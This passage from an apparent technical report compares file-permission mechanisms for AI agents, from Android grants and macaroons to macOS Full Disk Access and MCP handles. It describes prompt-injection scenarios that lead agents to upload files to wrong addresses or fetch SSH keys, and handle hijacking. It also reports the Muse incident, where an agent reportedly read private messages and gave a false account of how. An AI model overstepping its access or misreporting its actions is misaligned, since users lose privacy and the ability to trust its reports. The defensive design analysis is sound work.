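On Android, one app can let another read a single file. If Maria opens an email attachment in a PDF reader, the email app sends the reader an address such as `content://com.example.mail/attachments/17` and a flag that grants temporary read permission. When the reader requests the contents at that address, Android checks that the reader has permission, and the email app supplies them. The address need not reveal where the file is on disk. A third app that copies the address can't use it to read the file, because Android ties the permission to the reader.

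This grant normally ends when the reader closes the group of screens that received it, and the email app can withdraw it sooner. A file that Maria chooses in Android's picker remains available to the app until the phone restarts. Access continues after the restart if the app requests persistent permission and the service that supplies the file allows it.

Google Drive's `drive.file` scope gives online applications access to individual files. It covers files the application created and files the user opens with the application or selects in Google's picker. Drive checks each request against the permissions of that application and that user, so knowing a file's identifier is not enough to access it. The scope lets the application read, edit and delete these files, and it sets no expiry date for each file. The user can end this access by disconnecting the application from their Google account.

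capOS describes this arrangement as a reinvention of capabilities on top of a service built around broad access. Its proposed picker would return a capability for one object, with writing already removed if the user chose read-only access. Android's temporary grant is closer to what Maria needs for her accountant, because it ends with the task by default. With Drive, somebody has to remember to remove the access.

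### Presigned links

Android and Drive look up each grant in a record. Cloud storage services can avoid keeping a record for each grant by putting its restrictions in a signed link, called a presigned URL. With Amazon S3, a widely used storage service, an application that has an access key can create a presigned URL without contacting Amazon. The application uses its secret key to compute a signature over the operation (downloading or uploading), the server's name, the file's address in storage, the time of signing and the link's lifetime, then adds the signature to the link.

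When someone opens the link, S3 recomputes the signature from the request. If the person has changed the file's address or extended the lifetime, the result doesn't match the signature in the link and S3 refuses the request. The current signing method allows a lifetime of up to seven days. Like Maria's host, S3 checks whether the link has expired only when a transfer starts.

The signature does not identify the person using a presigned link, so anyone who finds the link in a chat, a browser history or a server log can use it until it expires. This is still safer than an unlisted web address that never expires. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) counts unlisted addresses among the pure bearer tokens on which most cloud services rely. If the link allows uploads, whoever has it can store any file at that address unless the signature also covers a checksum of the contents.

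As with the signed tokens described earlier, the signature does not record uses, so a second request is as valid as the first unless the service keeps a counter, as Maria's host does. Without a stored record, it is also difficult to cancel one link early. The owner can delete the file or disable the signing key, but disabling the key breaks every other link signed with it.

### Macaroons

A presigned link has fixed restrictions. Birgisson and colleagues designed macaroons, bearer tokens whose holders can add restrictions, called caveats, but not remove them. Macaroons use HMAC, a function that computes a short code from a key and a message. Nobody can produce the right code without the key, or work out the key from the code.

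Suppose a storage service gives Maria's host a macaroon for all her documents. The service picks a random identifier `n`, computes the code `s0` with its secret key `K`, and sends the host `n` and `s0`. The host wants the agent to read one file before 14:10, so it adds three caveats. Each code becomes the key for the next one:

```
s0 = HMAC(K,  n)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "file = tax-2025.pdf")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "operation = read")
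s3 = HMAC(s2, "time < 14:10")
```

The agent receives `n`, the three caveats and `s3`. When it requests the file, the service recomputes the whole chain from `K` and compares the result with `s3`. It then checks every caveat against the request.

The agent would need `s2` to remove the time limit and `s1` to change "read" to "write", but it can work out neither from `s3`. It can still give a second agent a stricter macaroon without contacting the service, by adding "time < 14:05" and computing a new code with `s3` as the key. Adding "time < 18:00" would not extend the time limit, because every caveat must hold. The service also refuses the request if it cannot confirm a caveat, for instance one it does not understand.

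The host has to add the caveats before the agent receives the macaroon. If the agent received the original and made a narrower copy, it would still have the original, and an injected instruction could make it use that one.

A caveat can also require proof from another service, for example that the person making the request is logged in as Maria. The other service supplies the proof as a second macaroon, which may be valid for only a few seconds. Maria's software binds the proof to the original macaroon before sending both, so that a dishonest site that receives the proof by mistake can't reuse it for its own request.

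Macaroons do not count uses either. For revocation, Birgisson and colleagues suggest very short lifetimes or a caveat that requires fresh approval from a revocation service. Only the service that issued a macaroon can verify it, because verification requires `K`. In the presentation *Macaroons*, Madden (2024) gives the lack of a standard as one reason to avoid using them.

### Revocation and confinement

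Two old objections to capabilities are that they can't be revoked and that they can't be kept from spreading. Miller and colleagues answered both in 2003, as did Miller and Shapiro.

The first objection starts from a fact that both papers accept. Once a program holds a capability, nobody else can remove it, and the capability is enough to get access. The solution is to give the program a capability for an intermediary instead of the file. If Maria wants an accounting program to read her tax return until Friday, she gives it a capability for a forwarder, a small program that passes requests on to the file. She keeps another capability that lets her switch the forwarder off on Friday. The accounting program's capability then stops working, as do any copies it gave to other programs. Redell described this method in 1974, and later systems used it.

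Miller and Shapiro think critics overlooked the method because they looked only at direct permissions. The accounting program had permission to use the forwarder but not the tax return itself, so there was no direct permission to revoke. An auditor can make the same mistake by listing only the programs with direct permission to use the tax return, which would leave out the accounting program.

But someone has to set up the forwarder in advance. capOS acknowledges that the owner of a Drive file can reduce anyone's access at any time, while a capability system can do this only for capabilities that go through a revoker. Maria's file reference meets this condition because marking the host's record as revoked has the same effect as switching off the forwarder.

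The objection that capabilities can spread between programs is harder to dismiss for agents. Its best-known version is an attack Boebert published in 1984. A program with secret data may read from a public area of memory but must not write to it. A second program, which has permission to write there, copies its write capability into the public area. The first program reads the capability and can now write secrets where anyone can see them.

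Miller and colleagues reply that the attack works only if programs can copy capabilities as ordinary data. Most capability systems keep capabilities separate from data, so a program that can only read data from the public area gets no usable capability from it. These systems also let one program pass a capability to another only if the first already has a capability for reaching the second. A group of programs with no connection to the outside therefore cannot pass anything out.

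But they concede that Boebert was right about systems that cannot tell capabilities from data, and an agent's handle is ordinary text. Binding the handle to Maria's agent stops other programs from using a copy, but the agent can still act on their behalf. Miller and Shapiro describe how a program without permission to read a file can still learn its contents if another program sends it the text. An agent that can read a file and send messages could be persuaded to send the text this way.

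Their own method confines a program by controlling everything it starts with. A customer who distrusts a calculator's maker takes only the code, starts it herself and decides which capabilities it gets. The calculator cannot report to its maker unless she gives it a way to. This would not work for a calculator already running on the maker's website, because the customer cannot know what else it is connected to. The same is true of a hosted language model. The method also does not cover covert channels, such as signalling through the timing of an action.

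### The mechanisms compared

In this table, the destination is whoever can use the grant. None of the mechanisms controls where that recipient sends the file's contents afterwards.

| Mechanism | Destination | Operation | Expiry | Use count | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unix file descriptor | Receiving program | Read, write or both | When the program closes it or exits | No limit | No general way for the sender |
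| Capsicum descriptor | Receiving program | Chosen from about 60 rights | When the program closes it or exits | No limit | No general way for the sender |
| macOS picker | One app | Read, or read and write | When the app exits, unless it saves a bookmark | No limit | The app can give up access |
| Flatpak document portal | Listed apps | Read, write, delete or share | End of session, or none | No limit | User can remove access |
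| Web file input | One page | Read | When the user leaves the page | No limit | None for data already read |
| Android URI grant | One app | Read, write or both | End of task or restart, unless the app keeps it | No limit | Supplying app can withdraw it |
| Google Drive `drive.file` | One application, for one user | Read, edit and delete | None | No limit | User disconnects the application |
| Presigned S3 URL | Anyone with the link | One operation, such as download | Up to seven days | No limit without extra state | Disable the key or delete the file |
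| Macaroon | Anyone who has it, unless a caveat restricts this | Set by caveats | Set by caveats | No limit without extra state | Short lifetime or a revocation service |

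## Desktop permissions on macOS and Windows

The macOS file picker suits an app whose user knows which file to open. An agent that has to find files itself needs broader access. For this, desktop systems offer a standing permission that covers whole folders or nearly the whole disk and lasts until the user withdraws it.

### Full Disk Access and folder permissions

On a Mac, an app needs the user's consent to open files in Documents, Downloads, Desktop, iCloud Drive and network volumes, according to Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS*. The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025) adds removable disks, other companies' cloud storage and Time Machine backups to the list. The user can turn an app's access to each location on or off under Files & Folders in System Settings.

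Full Disk Access is a separate switch that covers all of these locations, as well as data from other apps such as Mail, Messages and Safari. Apple created it for programs like backup software. An app cannot give itself this permission through code, so the user has to turn it on in System Settings (Shivam, 2026, *AI agents take over PCs built for humans, forcing operating system rethink*). The ordinary permissions on each file still apply.

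Many users probably don't realise how much access they are granting. Gruber (2026), in *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access*, points out that on an iPhone no permission lets another company's app read the user's email or iMessages. People who are used to that may approve every request on a Mac and assume Apple still protects their messages.

The narrower folder permissions don't cover the hidden folder that normally holds SSH keys, so an unsandboxed agent can read the keys without triggering a folder prompt. macOS also gives command-line tools the permissions of the app that started them. According to the Eclectic Light Company's *Gaining access to privacy-protected folders* (2025), people who want these tools to reach protected folders normally have to give Full Disk Access to Terminal, the Mac's command-line app. An agent started from Terminal then gets the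 same access, even though the user never approved the agent.

### The dispute over Muse

Muse is a personal agent that Meta launched in the United States on 8 September 2026. Centrum.cz's *Metin agent Muse tvrdil, že viděl jen notifikace* reports that on 19 September, Muse sent Jason Aten, a technology columnist for *Inc.*, an unrequested article idea that came from a private conversation in Apple's Messages app. When Aten asked how Muse had learned of it, the agent replied that it had read the notifications on his screen.

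Aten did not believe this. He found that Muse had synced his Messages database up to row 187,462, far more than a few notifications would explain. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission* quotes him as saying he remembers explicitly refusing access to his messages and calendar.

Meta replied on 30 September that Muse can read messages only if the user turns on both Full Disk Access and a Messages connector inside Muse. Meta executive David Singleton said that even a bug in the app could not bypass these protections, according to NDTV Profit's *Meta Pushes Back On Muse Privacy Claims, Says Message Access Requires Permissions*. He also said that Muse's explanation about notifications was wrong.

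Aten maintained that Full Disk Access was off and that Muse was not in the list of apps that had it. But Heer (2026), in *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*, reads one of Aten's later columns as suggesting that he had turned the permission on and then off again, and that Muse could still read his messages afterward. If so, macOS may have a flaw. Jeff Johnson, a Mac developer who tried to reproduce the events, concluded that Aten must have granted Full Disk Access at some point.

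Another developer's test supports part of Meta's account. In *Muse privacy and trust*, Reece (2026) describes adding code to an unsandboxed Mac app to read the Messages database, which macOS blocked. He then tried to reach the database by controlling Terminal from the app, but this triggered a prompt that Aten would have noticed.

Still, the two settings Meta described do not offer equal protection. macOS enforces Full Disk Access, but the connector is a setting in Meta's own software. Security researcher Patrick Wardle, quoted in TecnoAndroid's *macOS, Apple cambia l'Accesso completo al disco dopo il caso Muse*, pointed out that any app with Full Disk Access can technically read chats and browser data. When asked how Muse could be an exception, Meta's press office repeated its earlier statement. Aten says he declined the connector and later found it enabled. If he had granted Full Disk Access,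 only Meta's software could have prevented Muse from reading his messages.

Nobody has settled what happened, partly because macOS gives users little to check. *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening* (Tsai, 2026), a Mac developer's list of faults in Full Disk Access, notes that users cannot see what an app did with the permission. The agent's own explanation doesn't settle the matter either, since Meta says it was false. A host that issued a reference for each file would at least have a record of who chose the Messages database and when.

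### Apple's changes in macOS 27.3

On 2 October 2026, Apple announced on its developer site that it would add controls to Full Disk Access. In the post, which Gruber quotes, Apple complained that some developers were using the permission in ways that exposed files, mail, messages and browsing history without users' full understanding. Apple warned that the risks would "grow substantially" as AI agents became more capable and autonomous. It did not name Meta or any other company.

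The controls appeared on 16 November in the second beta of macOS 27.3. *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026) reports that when the user adds an app, the default button is now "Choose Folders", which limits the app to the protected folders the user selects. To give an app full access, the user has to click "Bypass System Protections", approve each type of data separately with a red button, turn on Full Disk Access, enter a password and confirm once more.

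Engadget's *Apple adds new disk controls to prevent AI agents from running amok* quotes the warning to users that the Mac "will not be able to protect your data" from the app. Users must approve permissions that include reading, changing, deleting and exporting all their data, and viewing hidden and recently deleted photos.

Apple had not released the update to the public by the start of December. appgefahren's *macOS 27.3 Beta 3 ist da* reports a third test version about two weeks after the second, and IBTimes Australia's *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents* predicts a public release in December. The new screens will appear only for new requests, so anyone who has already given an agent Full Disk Access will have to find and change the setting. According to TecnoAndroid's *macOS 27.3, il Full Disk Access diventa selettivo su Mac*, replacing full access with selected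 folders requires removing the app from the list and adding it again.

Letting users choose folders is an improvement, but Tsai finds two faults that matter for agents. First, an app cannot request specific folders from macOS or check which ones it received. The developer has to explain in the app's instructions which folders to select, and Apple advises users who are unsure to contact the developer. Second, there is no read-only option, so an agent that only needs to read files in a folder can also change or delete them.

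### Agent accounts on Windows

Windows 11 treats agents separately from other apps. *Windows 11 AI Consent Now Required for Agent File Access* (Mills, 2026) describes rules introduced in a December 2025 update. By default, an agent cannot access six personal folders: Desktop, Documents, Downloads, Music, Pictures and Videos. When it tries to open something in one of them, Windows asks the user for consent. The user can allow access permanently, require a new request at each interaction, or refuse. Consent applies only to the agent that requested it.

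However, the six folders share one permission setting, so Maria cannot let an agent into Documents while keeping it out of Pictures. Microsoft has indicated that it may offer finer choices.

Each agent runs under its own Windows account in an agent workspace, a separate session alongside the user's. The workspace records the agent's activity and keeps the agent from disrupting the user's desktop. The separate account helps with the problem, described earlier, that an access list cannot distinguish an agent from Maria when both use her account. Microsoft says it isolates agents because of prompt injection, but an agent with consent can still follow an instruction hidden in a document it is allowed to read.

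These protections are still limited to an experimental feature that is off by default. In October 2026 Shivam described agent accounts and workspaces as part of a framework that Microsoft was still developing. Microsoft was also working on MCP servers that run under a separate agent account and can't access the user's files or credentials unless someone grants them access.

Shivam also notes that models people run through third-party software, such as OpenClaw, do not appear in the Windows settings for AI components. OpenClaw has its own setup screen, with profiles called Read-only, Standard and Full access. The Read-only profile still lets the agent see the screen and device information, but the agent needs at least Standard to edit files. A user with several agents may therefore have to learn several sets of permissions, some enforced by Windows and some by the agents' own software.

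### A proposed setting for Gemini

Google appears to be considering an even broader permission for its Gemini app on the Mac. ITPro's *New Google Gemini setting could give AI tool broad access*, from October 2026, describes a setting that the news site TestingCatalog found under "Additional sandbox options". The setting would let Gemini read, create, change and delete files anywhere on the Mac, including those outside the folders the user has connected. It would also let Gemini send data over the network and operate apps such as Mail and Messages without asking each time.

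Google had not enabled the setting when ITPro reported on it, and it was unclear when it might. A Mac app cannot give itself Full Disk Access, so users would presumably also have to grant that access through Apple's screens.

Gemini would still ask before buying something, creating an account, accepting legal terms or changing sensitive information about the user. That list does not include uploading a private file to a website, which is the step that matters most for Maria's tax return.

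### What Maria would have to grant

Suppose `tax-2025.pdf` is in Maria's Documents folder, and her agent has to find it and send it to her accountant. The table shows the least access she could grant under each arrangement.

| Permission | Smallest grant that includes the tax return | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| macOS Files & Folders | The Documents folder | When Maria switches it off |
| macOS Full Disk Access | Nearly the whole disk | When Maria switches it off |
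| macOS 27.3 test version, "Choose Folders" | The protected folder she selects | When Maria removes it |
| Windows 11 agent consent | Six personal folders | At the next interaction, if she chose to be asked each time; otherwise when she withdraws it |
| Gemini's proposed setting | Any file on the Mac | No time limit described |

The Windows option to ask each time comes closest to her ten-minute limit, although each approval opens all six folders. macOS 27.3 also has an option to ask each time, but TecnoAndroid describes it as a setting for apps that control other apps. The other permissions in the table don't expire at 14:10, so the agent can open the return again next month during an unrelated task.

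These permissions control whether a program can open a file. They don't restrict uploads to the accountant's website or limit their number, and the agent has already passed the file check by the time it contacts a website. If an email tricks the agent into sending the return to the wrong address, these settings wouldn't make macOS or Windows stop it.

More detailed warnings would not fix this. Apple's new screen lists everything an app could do with Maria's data, which helps her decide whether to trust the app at all, but she answers the questions once, before most of the agent's tasks exist. Some Mac permissions, such as access to contacts, let the developer display a reason for the request, and Tsai quotes a blogger who expects the same for Full Disk Access. That reason would still have to cover every task, and macOS could not restrict the agent to it.

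Consent screens also don't seek permission from other people whose data is on the computer. ChatGPT's Messages plugin for the Mac, which OpenAI released in August 2026, requires Full Disk Access too. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) objected that the people he writes to would never learn that a third party was inside the app. Maria's return might contain details about her husband or a business partner, and a file reference would not require their consent either. It would only limit how much of their information she could expose by mistake.

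### The case for broad grants

Some useful tasks need access to many files. The Eclectic Light Company's *Why all this privacy protection?* (2025) gives the example of a tool that indexes documents containing certain keywords. The tool cannot rely on the user to pick each document, because the index is meant to find them. Agents often have the same problem. In Shivam's example, an agent must consult an invoice, an email and a spreadsheet before drafting a reply, and a user who had to find them all first would already have done much of the work.

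Developers also use Full Disk Access to get around missing features in macOS. Tsai says that all but one of his apps use it, although they often don't need the whole disk. His spam filter needs the user's mail but not their messages or browser history, and macOS had no permission for mail alone. His example supports better narrow permissions as much as it supports keeping Full Disk Access.

A standing grant also means fewer interruptions. Gruber uses several apps that would be "severely hampered" if he had to authorise every action. Frequent prompts may also make people less careful. In 2024, Apple tested a version of macOS that asked users every week to reapprove apps that record the screen, and TidBITS's *macOS 15 Sequoia’s Excessive Permissions Prompts Will Hurt Security* (2024) argued that the repetition reduced security awareness. According to Techlicious, Anthropic found that Claude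 Code users approved 93% of its permission prompts, which the company associates with "approval fatigue". Most of the requests may have been reasonable, so the figure alone doesn't show that people had stopped reading them. But it does suggest that prompting for every file would catch few bad requests.

Heer raises a different concern about competition. Apple's assistant, Siri, can use data from apps unless the user excludes them, while other companies' agents have to ask for access. If Apple makes broad access harder to grant, rival agents will fall further behind, however trustworthy they are, though Heer doubts that this is Apple's motive.

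These arguments are much stronger for reading files than for sending them. An agent may have to search hundreds of documents to find the right tax return, but it needs to upload only one. Tsai uses a program called Little Snitch to block most apps on his Mac from the network, so he worries less about what they can read. An agent that relies on a hosted model can't be cut off in this way, because whatever it reads goes to the model's provider. Its host could still let it search Documents freely and prompt Maria only once, to approve the file that goes to the accountant, because a mistake at that step would be the hardest to undo.

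## The Model Context Protocol: from folder lists to handles

Desktop permissions apply to a program whatever task it is working on. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a more specific feature called Roots, which lets a host send a connected program a list of the folders that matter for the user's current work. The July 2026 version of MCP deprecated Roots, so it still works, but developers should stop building on it. The same version recommends handles for anything a program has to keep between calls, such as a shopping basket or an open browser. MCP still has no standard way for a user to pick one file and send it to a connected program, although two proposals would add one.

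### A list that servers could ignore

In MCP, a server is any program that offers tools to a host, even one running on the user's own computer. A root is the address of a folder or file on that computer, with an optional display name. When a server wants to know where to work, it requests the list, and the host returns something like this:

```
{ "roots": [
    { "uri": "file:///Users/maria/projects/website",
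      "name": "Website" } ] }
```

Hosts typically build the list from the project the user has open, or let the user choose folders and files.

Nothing in this exchange restricts the server. A server on Maria's computer normally has all of her file permissions, so it has the same access whether or not it follows the list. The Model Context Protocol's *Roots* page calls the list "informational guidance rather than an access-control mechanism" and recommends, but does not require, that servers stay within the listed folders.

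Earlier documentation was less clear. In the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification from June of that year, roots "define the boundaries of where servers can operate", which a developer could reasonably have taken to describe a security feature. Roots would still have been a crude boundary. Maria's host could have listed `tax-2025.pdf` as the only root, but a root has no fields for the permitted operation, the website, an expiry time or a number of uses.

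### Why MCP deprecated Roots

Van Gent (2026) argued for dropping Roots in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* (SEP-2577), one of the numbered proposals through which MCP changes. The proposal gives three reasons: few hosts and servers used Roots, servers did not have to respect the list, and developers had more explicit ways to provide the same information. They can pass a folder or file as a tool parameter, use a resource URI (the address of data that a server offers), or set the location in the server's configuration or environment variables.

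Van Gent also expects a security benefit, because Roots gives servers information about the user's file system, which they could use to look for files outside the listed folders. The benefit is probably small. A malicious server on Maria's computer can list her folders without Roots, and one on the internet cannot open them by path, although the paths might reveal her username.

Roots will stay in the specification until at least July 2027, but some libraries have already scheduled its removal. For example, mcpkit's *SEP-2577 Deprecations* schedules the removal for version 0.4.

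The complaint about this change is that MCP has lost its only file boundary. MCP's own *Provide roots* page for TypeScript developers supports this complaint, describing a root as "a boundary for its file operations" and adding that "nothing replaces it". The reply is that Roots was only ever informational, so MCP never had a file boundary.

The reply is right about malicious servers, but an honest server could still use the list to catch a bad path. Suppose an injected instruction makes Maria's agent request her private SSH key from a file-reading server. A server that checks each path against the roots would reject the request, and the model could not change the list because the host supplied it directly. For example, Playwright's browser server uses roots to limit which files it uploads.

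The recommended replacements differ in how well they preserve this check. A folder named in the server's configuration still comes from the user, so the server can use it as a limit. This is less flexible than Roots, which let a host notify a running server that the list had changed, because many programs read their configuration only when they start. A path in a tool parameter comes from the model, so if the server opens any path it receives, the injected request for the SSH key succeeds. Developers who relied on Roots as a limit should put the limit in the configuration and use the tool parameter only to choose a file within it. To restrict an untrusted server, they need a sandbox enforced by the operating system.

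### From sessions to handles

The July 2026 version also removed sessions. Until then, a remote server could give the host a session identifier, which the host included in a header of every later request but did not pass to the model. The server used the identifier to find whatever it had stored for that session, such as the contents of a shopping basket.

*Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (SEP-2567; Alexander, 2026) proposed removing sessions from the protocol, mainly because nobody had defined how long a session lasts. ChatGPT started a new session for every tool call, so a shopping basket could disappear before the agent added a second item. Most desktop applications kept one session from launch until the user quit, so separate conversations shared a basket. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a worse result of sharing a session, in which instructions from one conversation influence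 another.

A session also holds exactly one of each kind of object. Alexander's example is an agent that sends several subagents to research products. The subagents are preparing one order, so they should all add to the same basket, but they are visiting different sites at the same time, so each needs its own browser. Sharing a session makes them interfere with each other's browsing, while using separate sessions splits the order across several baskets.

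With handles, the agent creates each object separately:

```
create_basket()                                 returns "bsk_a1b2c3"
add_item(basket_id="bsk_a1b2c3", sku="shoes")   returns "1 item"
checkout(basket_id="bsk_a1b2c3")
```

The agent calls a tool that creates the basket. The server stores an empty basket and returns the handle `bsk_a1b2c3` in an ordinary tool result. The model then copies the handle into the arguments of each later call, and the server uses it to find the basket. In the shopping example, the main agent creates one basket and gives its handle to every subagent. Each subagent also calls `create_browser()` to get its own browser handle.

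MCP treats handles like any other text. The protocol has no handle type and no rule for how long a handle lasts, so each server sets its own. Many servers already worked this way. GitHub's, for instance, returns a number when an agent creates a pull request and takes that number in later calls.

Removing sessions also lets any copy of a server answer any request, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement. Hosts can now reuse a server's list of tools, which previously might have differed between sessions. A host with 20 subagents and five servers can fetch five lists, where before it might have had to fetch 100.

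The main drawback is that the model has to keep track of the handle. It might copy the handle incorrectly, or lose it when the host summarises a long conversation to save space. Alexander considers copying errors a minor problem, since models already work with file paths and commit hashes reliably. Because the handle is in the conversation, it is still there when the user reopens a saved chat.

Alexander also recommends telling the agent when a handle has expired, so it can create a new basket. Akuma's design gives the same error for every invalid handle, so strangers learn nothing. A server could do both by checking ownership first and reporting the expiry only to the owner. An expiry error is less useful for a file reference, because the agent shouldn't be able to create a replacement without Maria.

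A trusted server on Maria's computer could offer her file reference in the same form as the basket. One tool would open a file picker and return a handle, and another would accept the handle and a web address. MCP would carry only these two strings, so the server would have to enforce the website restriction, the ten-minute limit and the single use.

### How many servers used sessions

Alexander reports an automated survey of 1,000 randomly chosen open-source MCP servers, done to estimate how much the change would break. A language model read each server's code and classified how it used the session identifier.

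| Use of the session identifier | Share of servers |
|---|---|
| None in the application's own code | 90.0% |
| Standard connection code from MCP's TypeScript toolkit | 3.5% |
| Created during setup but never read | 2.8% |
| Storing application data, such as a basket | 2.5% |
| Routing requests through a proxy or gateway | 0.7% |
| Storing login data | 0.5% |

Only the last three groups, 3.7% of the sample, need real changes. For most of them the work is mechanical, but gateways that start a separate server for each session need a new design.

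The survey probably underestimates how many servers keep data between calls. A server that runs on the user's computer often stores its data in memory for as long as the program runs and never has a session identifier. Alexander describes these as the most common stateful servers. They will continue to work, but he advises their developers to switch to handles too. The survey also weights every project equally, so a widely used browser server counts the same as an abandoned experiment.

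MCP removed sessions without the transition period it gave Roots. A server that still needs sessions can stay on an older version of the protocol, and hosts that support both versions can connect to it.

### Possession is not authorization

Handles appear in places where session identifiers did not, including chat logs, instructions to subagents, clipboards and other people's screens. Backslash Security argues that "handle hijacking" therefore replaces session hijacking, and that anyone who has the handle can gain access.

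Alexander's answer is a rule that having a handle does not authorize someone to use it. If a server requires users to log in, it should check on every call whether the logged-in user may use the basket that the handle identifies. He compares this to Google Docs, where a document's identifier appears in the address bar and browser history but does not by itself let anyone open a private document. Backslash Security's warning therefore applies to servers that skip this check or have no login.

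Session identifiers were not always safer. Alexander notes that MCP's own Python toolkit looked up a session by its identifier without checking that the user making the request had created it. If an identifier leaked, anyone with an account on such a server could take over the session.

A server without logins has no user to check, so its handles are bearer tokens. Alexander recommends at least 128 bits from a secure random source and a limited lifetime. One of his suggested formats, the UUIDv4, has only 122 random bits, but the difference doesn't matter in practice.

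This rule departs from a pure capability system, in which a program that holds a reference needs no further permission. On a server with logins, the handle is only a name, and permission comes from the user's account, as with an access list. The rule exists because a model's handles are ordinary text, and Miller and colleagues conceded in their reply to Boebert that capabilities in that form are hard to contain.

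Separating the name from the permission partly brings back the confused deputy problem. If baskets had short numbers, an attacker could write "check out basket 17" on a web page and wait for the owner's agent to read it. The server would accept the request because the user does own the basket. Random handles are useful even on servers that check the user, because the attacker has to obtain the handle first.

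The check also makes sharing harder. Alexander lists handing a basket to a colleague as an advantage of handles, but a server that follows his rule will reject the colleague's account unless the server has some other record that the owner agreed to share. Subagents avoid this problem only because they normally use the same account, which also means the server cannot tell them apart. The record for Maria's tax return, by contrast, names a particular agent and task.

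### State handle hijacking

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* page describes state handle hijacking, the attack that the rule is meant to prevent. Suppose Maria's agent creates a basket on a shopping server, and she later posts a screenshot of the conversation in a support forum. An attacker with an ordinary account on the same server copies the basket's handle, `bsk_a1b2c3`, from the screenshot and calls `add_item` with it. If the server looks up baskets by handle alone, it adds the attacker's item to Maria's basket.

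The suggested remedy is to store each object under both the user ID and the handle, as `<user_id>:<handle>`. Maria's basket is stored as `maria:bsk_a1b2c3`. When the attacker presents the handle, the server looks for `attacker:bsk_a1b2c3` and finds nothing. The server has to take the user ID from the verified login token, because if it accepted an ID supplied by the caller, the attacker could enter Maria's. The page also recommends random handles and suggests expiry times.

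Under MCP, servers with logins must verify every request and must not treat possession of a handle as authentication (proof of who the caller is). But tying the handle to its owner is only a recommendation. A server that correctly identified every caller but let any of them use any handle would arguably meet both requirements and still be open to the attack. Automated tests may not catch this, since SEP-2567 is design guidance and has no official test suite, according to mcpkit.

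The remedy does not prevent prompt injection, because an agent that follows a planted instruction presents the right handle with Maria's own login. The damage may be small if the handle refers to a shopping basket, but if it refers to a file, the server would need the further restrictions in Maria's record.

### Two proposals for sending a file

MCP's basket handles refer to things a server already has. Maria's tax return is on her own disk, and MCP has no standard way for her to choose it and send it to a server. According to MCP's *File Uploads Charter*, servers that need a file currently write instructions asking for its path or its contents encoded as text.

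localden (2025), in *Binary Mode Elicitation for File Uploads*, suggested one solution, known as SEP-1306. The name is the GitHub username of Den Delimarsky, who works at Anthropic. The proposal extends elicitation, MCP's method for letting a server ask the user for information through the host. If Maria's accountant ran an MCP server, an upload would go as follows:

1. The server requests a PDF of up to 5 MB and supplies a web address for the upload, along with an upload identifier.
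2. The host shows a file dialog, and Maria picks `tax-2025.pdf`.
3. The host sends the file directly to that address, with the login token it uses for the server.
4. The host reports the file's name, size, type and upload identifier to the server.

The file does not pass through the model, but the server chooses the destination, and the host must use the exact address it receives. The proposal doesn't require that address to be on the server's own website. The host is supposed to show Maria which server requested the file, but the proposal doesn't ask it to show where the file will go. A host could add an origin check like the one in her record.

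In SEP-2356, a tool declares in advance that one of its arguments is a file. Harn, a programming language with experimental support for one revision of the draft, produces declarations like this:

```
"tax_return": {
  "type": "string",
  "format": "uri",
  "x-mcp-file": { "accept": ["application/pdf"],
                  "maxSize": 5000000 } }
```

The model calls the tool and leaves this argument empty. The host notices the `x-mcp-file` marker, gets a file from Maria, and inserts the file's contents into the call before sending it. Arcade, a company that makes tools for agents, describes a later version of the draft in which the host can use a file Maria has already attached to the conversation, show her a file picker, or give the model a short list of candidates. The host must not open a path that the model supplies.

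This is close to the powerbox that capability researchers described, except for the list of candidates. An injected instruction could cause the model to choose the wrong file from the list, but could not give it access to any file outside the list.

| | SEP-1306 | SEP-2356 |
|---|---|---|
| How the request begins | The server asks the user for a file | The model calls a tool with a file argument |
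| Who chooses the file | The user | The user, or the model from the host's list |
| How the contents travel | Separate upload to the server's address | Inside the tool call |
| File type and size | Yes | Yes |
| Number of files | One or several | Depends on the tool's argument |
| Expiry | No field | No field in Harn's version |
| Number of uses | No field | No field in Harn's version |

The type and size limits describe the files the server expects. They would not stop Maria from sending last year's return by mistake, and they give little protection against an attacker. Harn, for example, infers a file's type from its extension, so a private key renamed `key.pdf` counts as a PDF.

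The missing expiry and use count matter less when Maria picks the file in a dialog, because her choice applies to one request and the agent gets no handle to a file on her disk that it could reuse later. But she has to be at her computer to answer the dialog. SEP-2356's other two options don't require her to be there, because the host can use a file she attached earlier or the model can choose one from the host's list. Arcade mentions no limit on how long such a file stays available or how many calls may use it. Neither proposal limits how long the server may keep its copy.

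Neither proposal controls where a tool sends a file after receiving it. Suppose a general upload tool takes a file and a web address. Under SEP-2356, Maria would choose the file in a picker, but the model would still write the address. An injected instruction could therefore make the model give the tool the wrong address for Maria's file.

### When nobody is there to pick a file

Arcade mainly objects that the SEP-2356 draft assumes someone is present. An agent might start an eight-hour job in the evening and stop five minutes later at a file picker. Under the draft, a host that cannot show a picker prompts for a path or declines the request. Arcade also argues that a list of candidates is too limited for a request such as "send my Q2 earnings to my accountant", because a capable agent could find the file itself.

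Arcade's own product lets the model write a path. A small program on the user's computer intercepts the tool call, reads the file and replaces the path with the contents. This keeps the file out of the model's context, and it already works with Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and VS Code. But the program reads files with the user's permissions, and Arcade mentions no limit on which ones, so an injected instruction could get the model to write the path to Maria's SSH key.

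Arcade recognises this danger and proposes that MCP let hosts open paths supplied by the model only within limits the user has set, such as a project folder or the files already in the conversation. This would work much like Roots, except that the host would enforce the limit. The proposal would suit a coding agent in a project folder. If Maria set the limit to her Documents folder, however, every other document there would still be exposed, and nothing in the proposal would restrict where the agent sends them. If she knows before she leaves which file the agent will need, a file reference with a longer expiry time would be safer.

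### Status of the proposals

MCP set up a File Uploads Working Group on 23 April 2026, led by Delimarsky, with members from Anthropic and OpenAI. It works mainly on SEP-2356, which it aimed to finish by the end of May. MCP's late-November index of proposals lists neither SEP-2356 nor SEP-1306 as accepted or final. SEP-1306 describes itself as exploratory.

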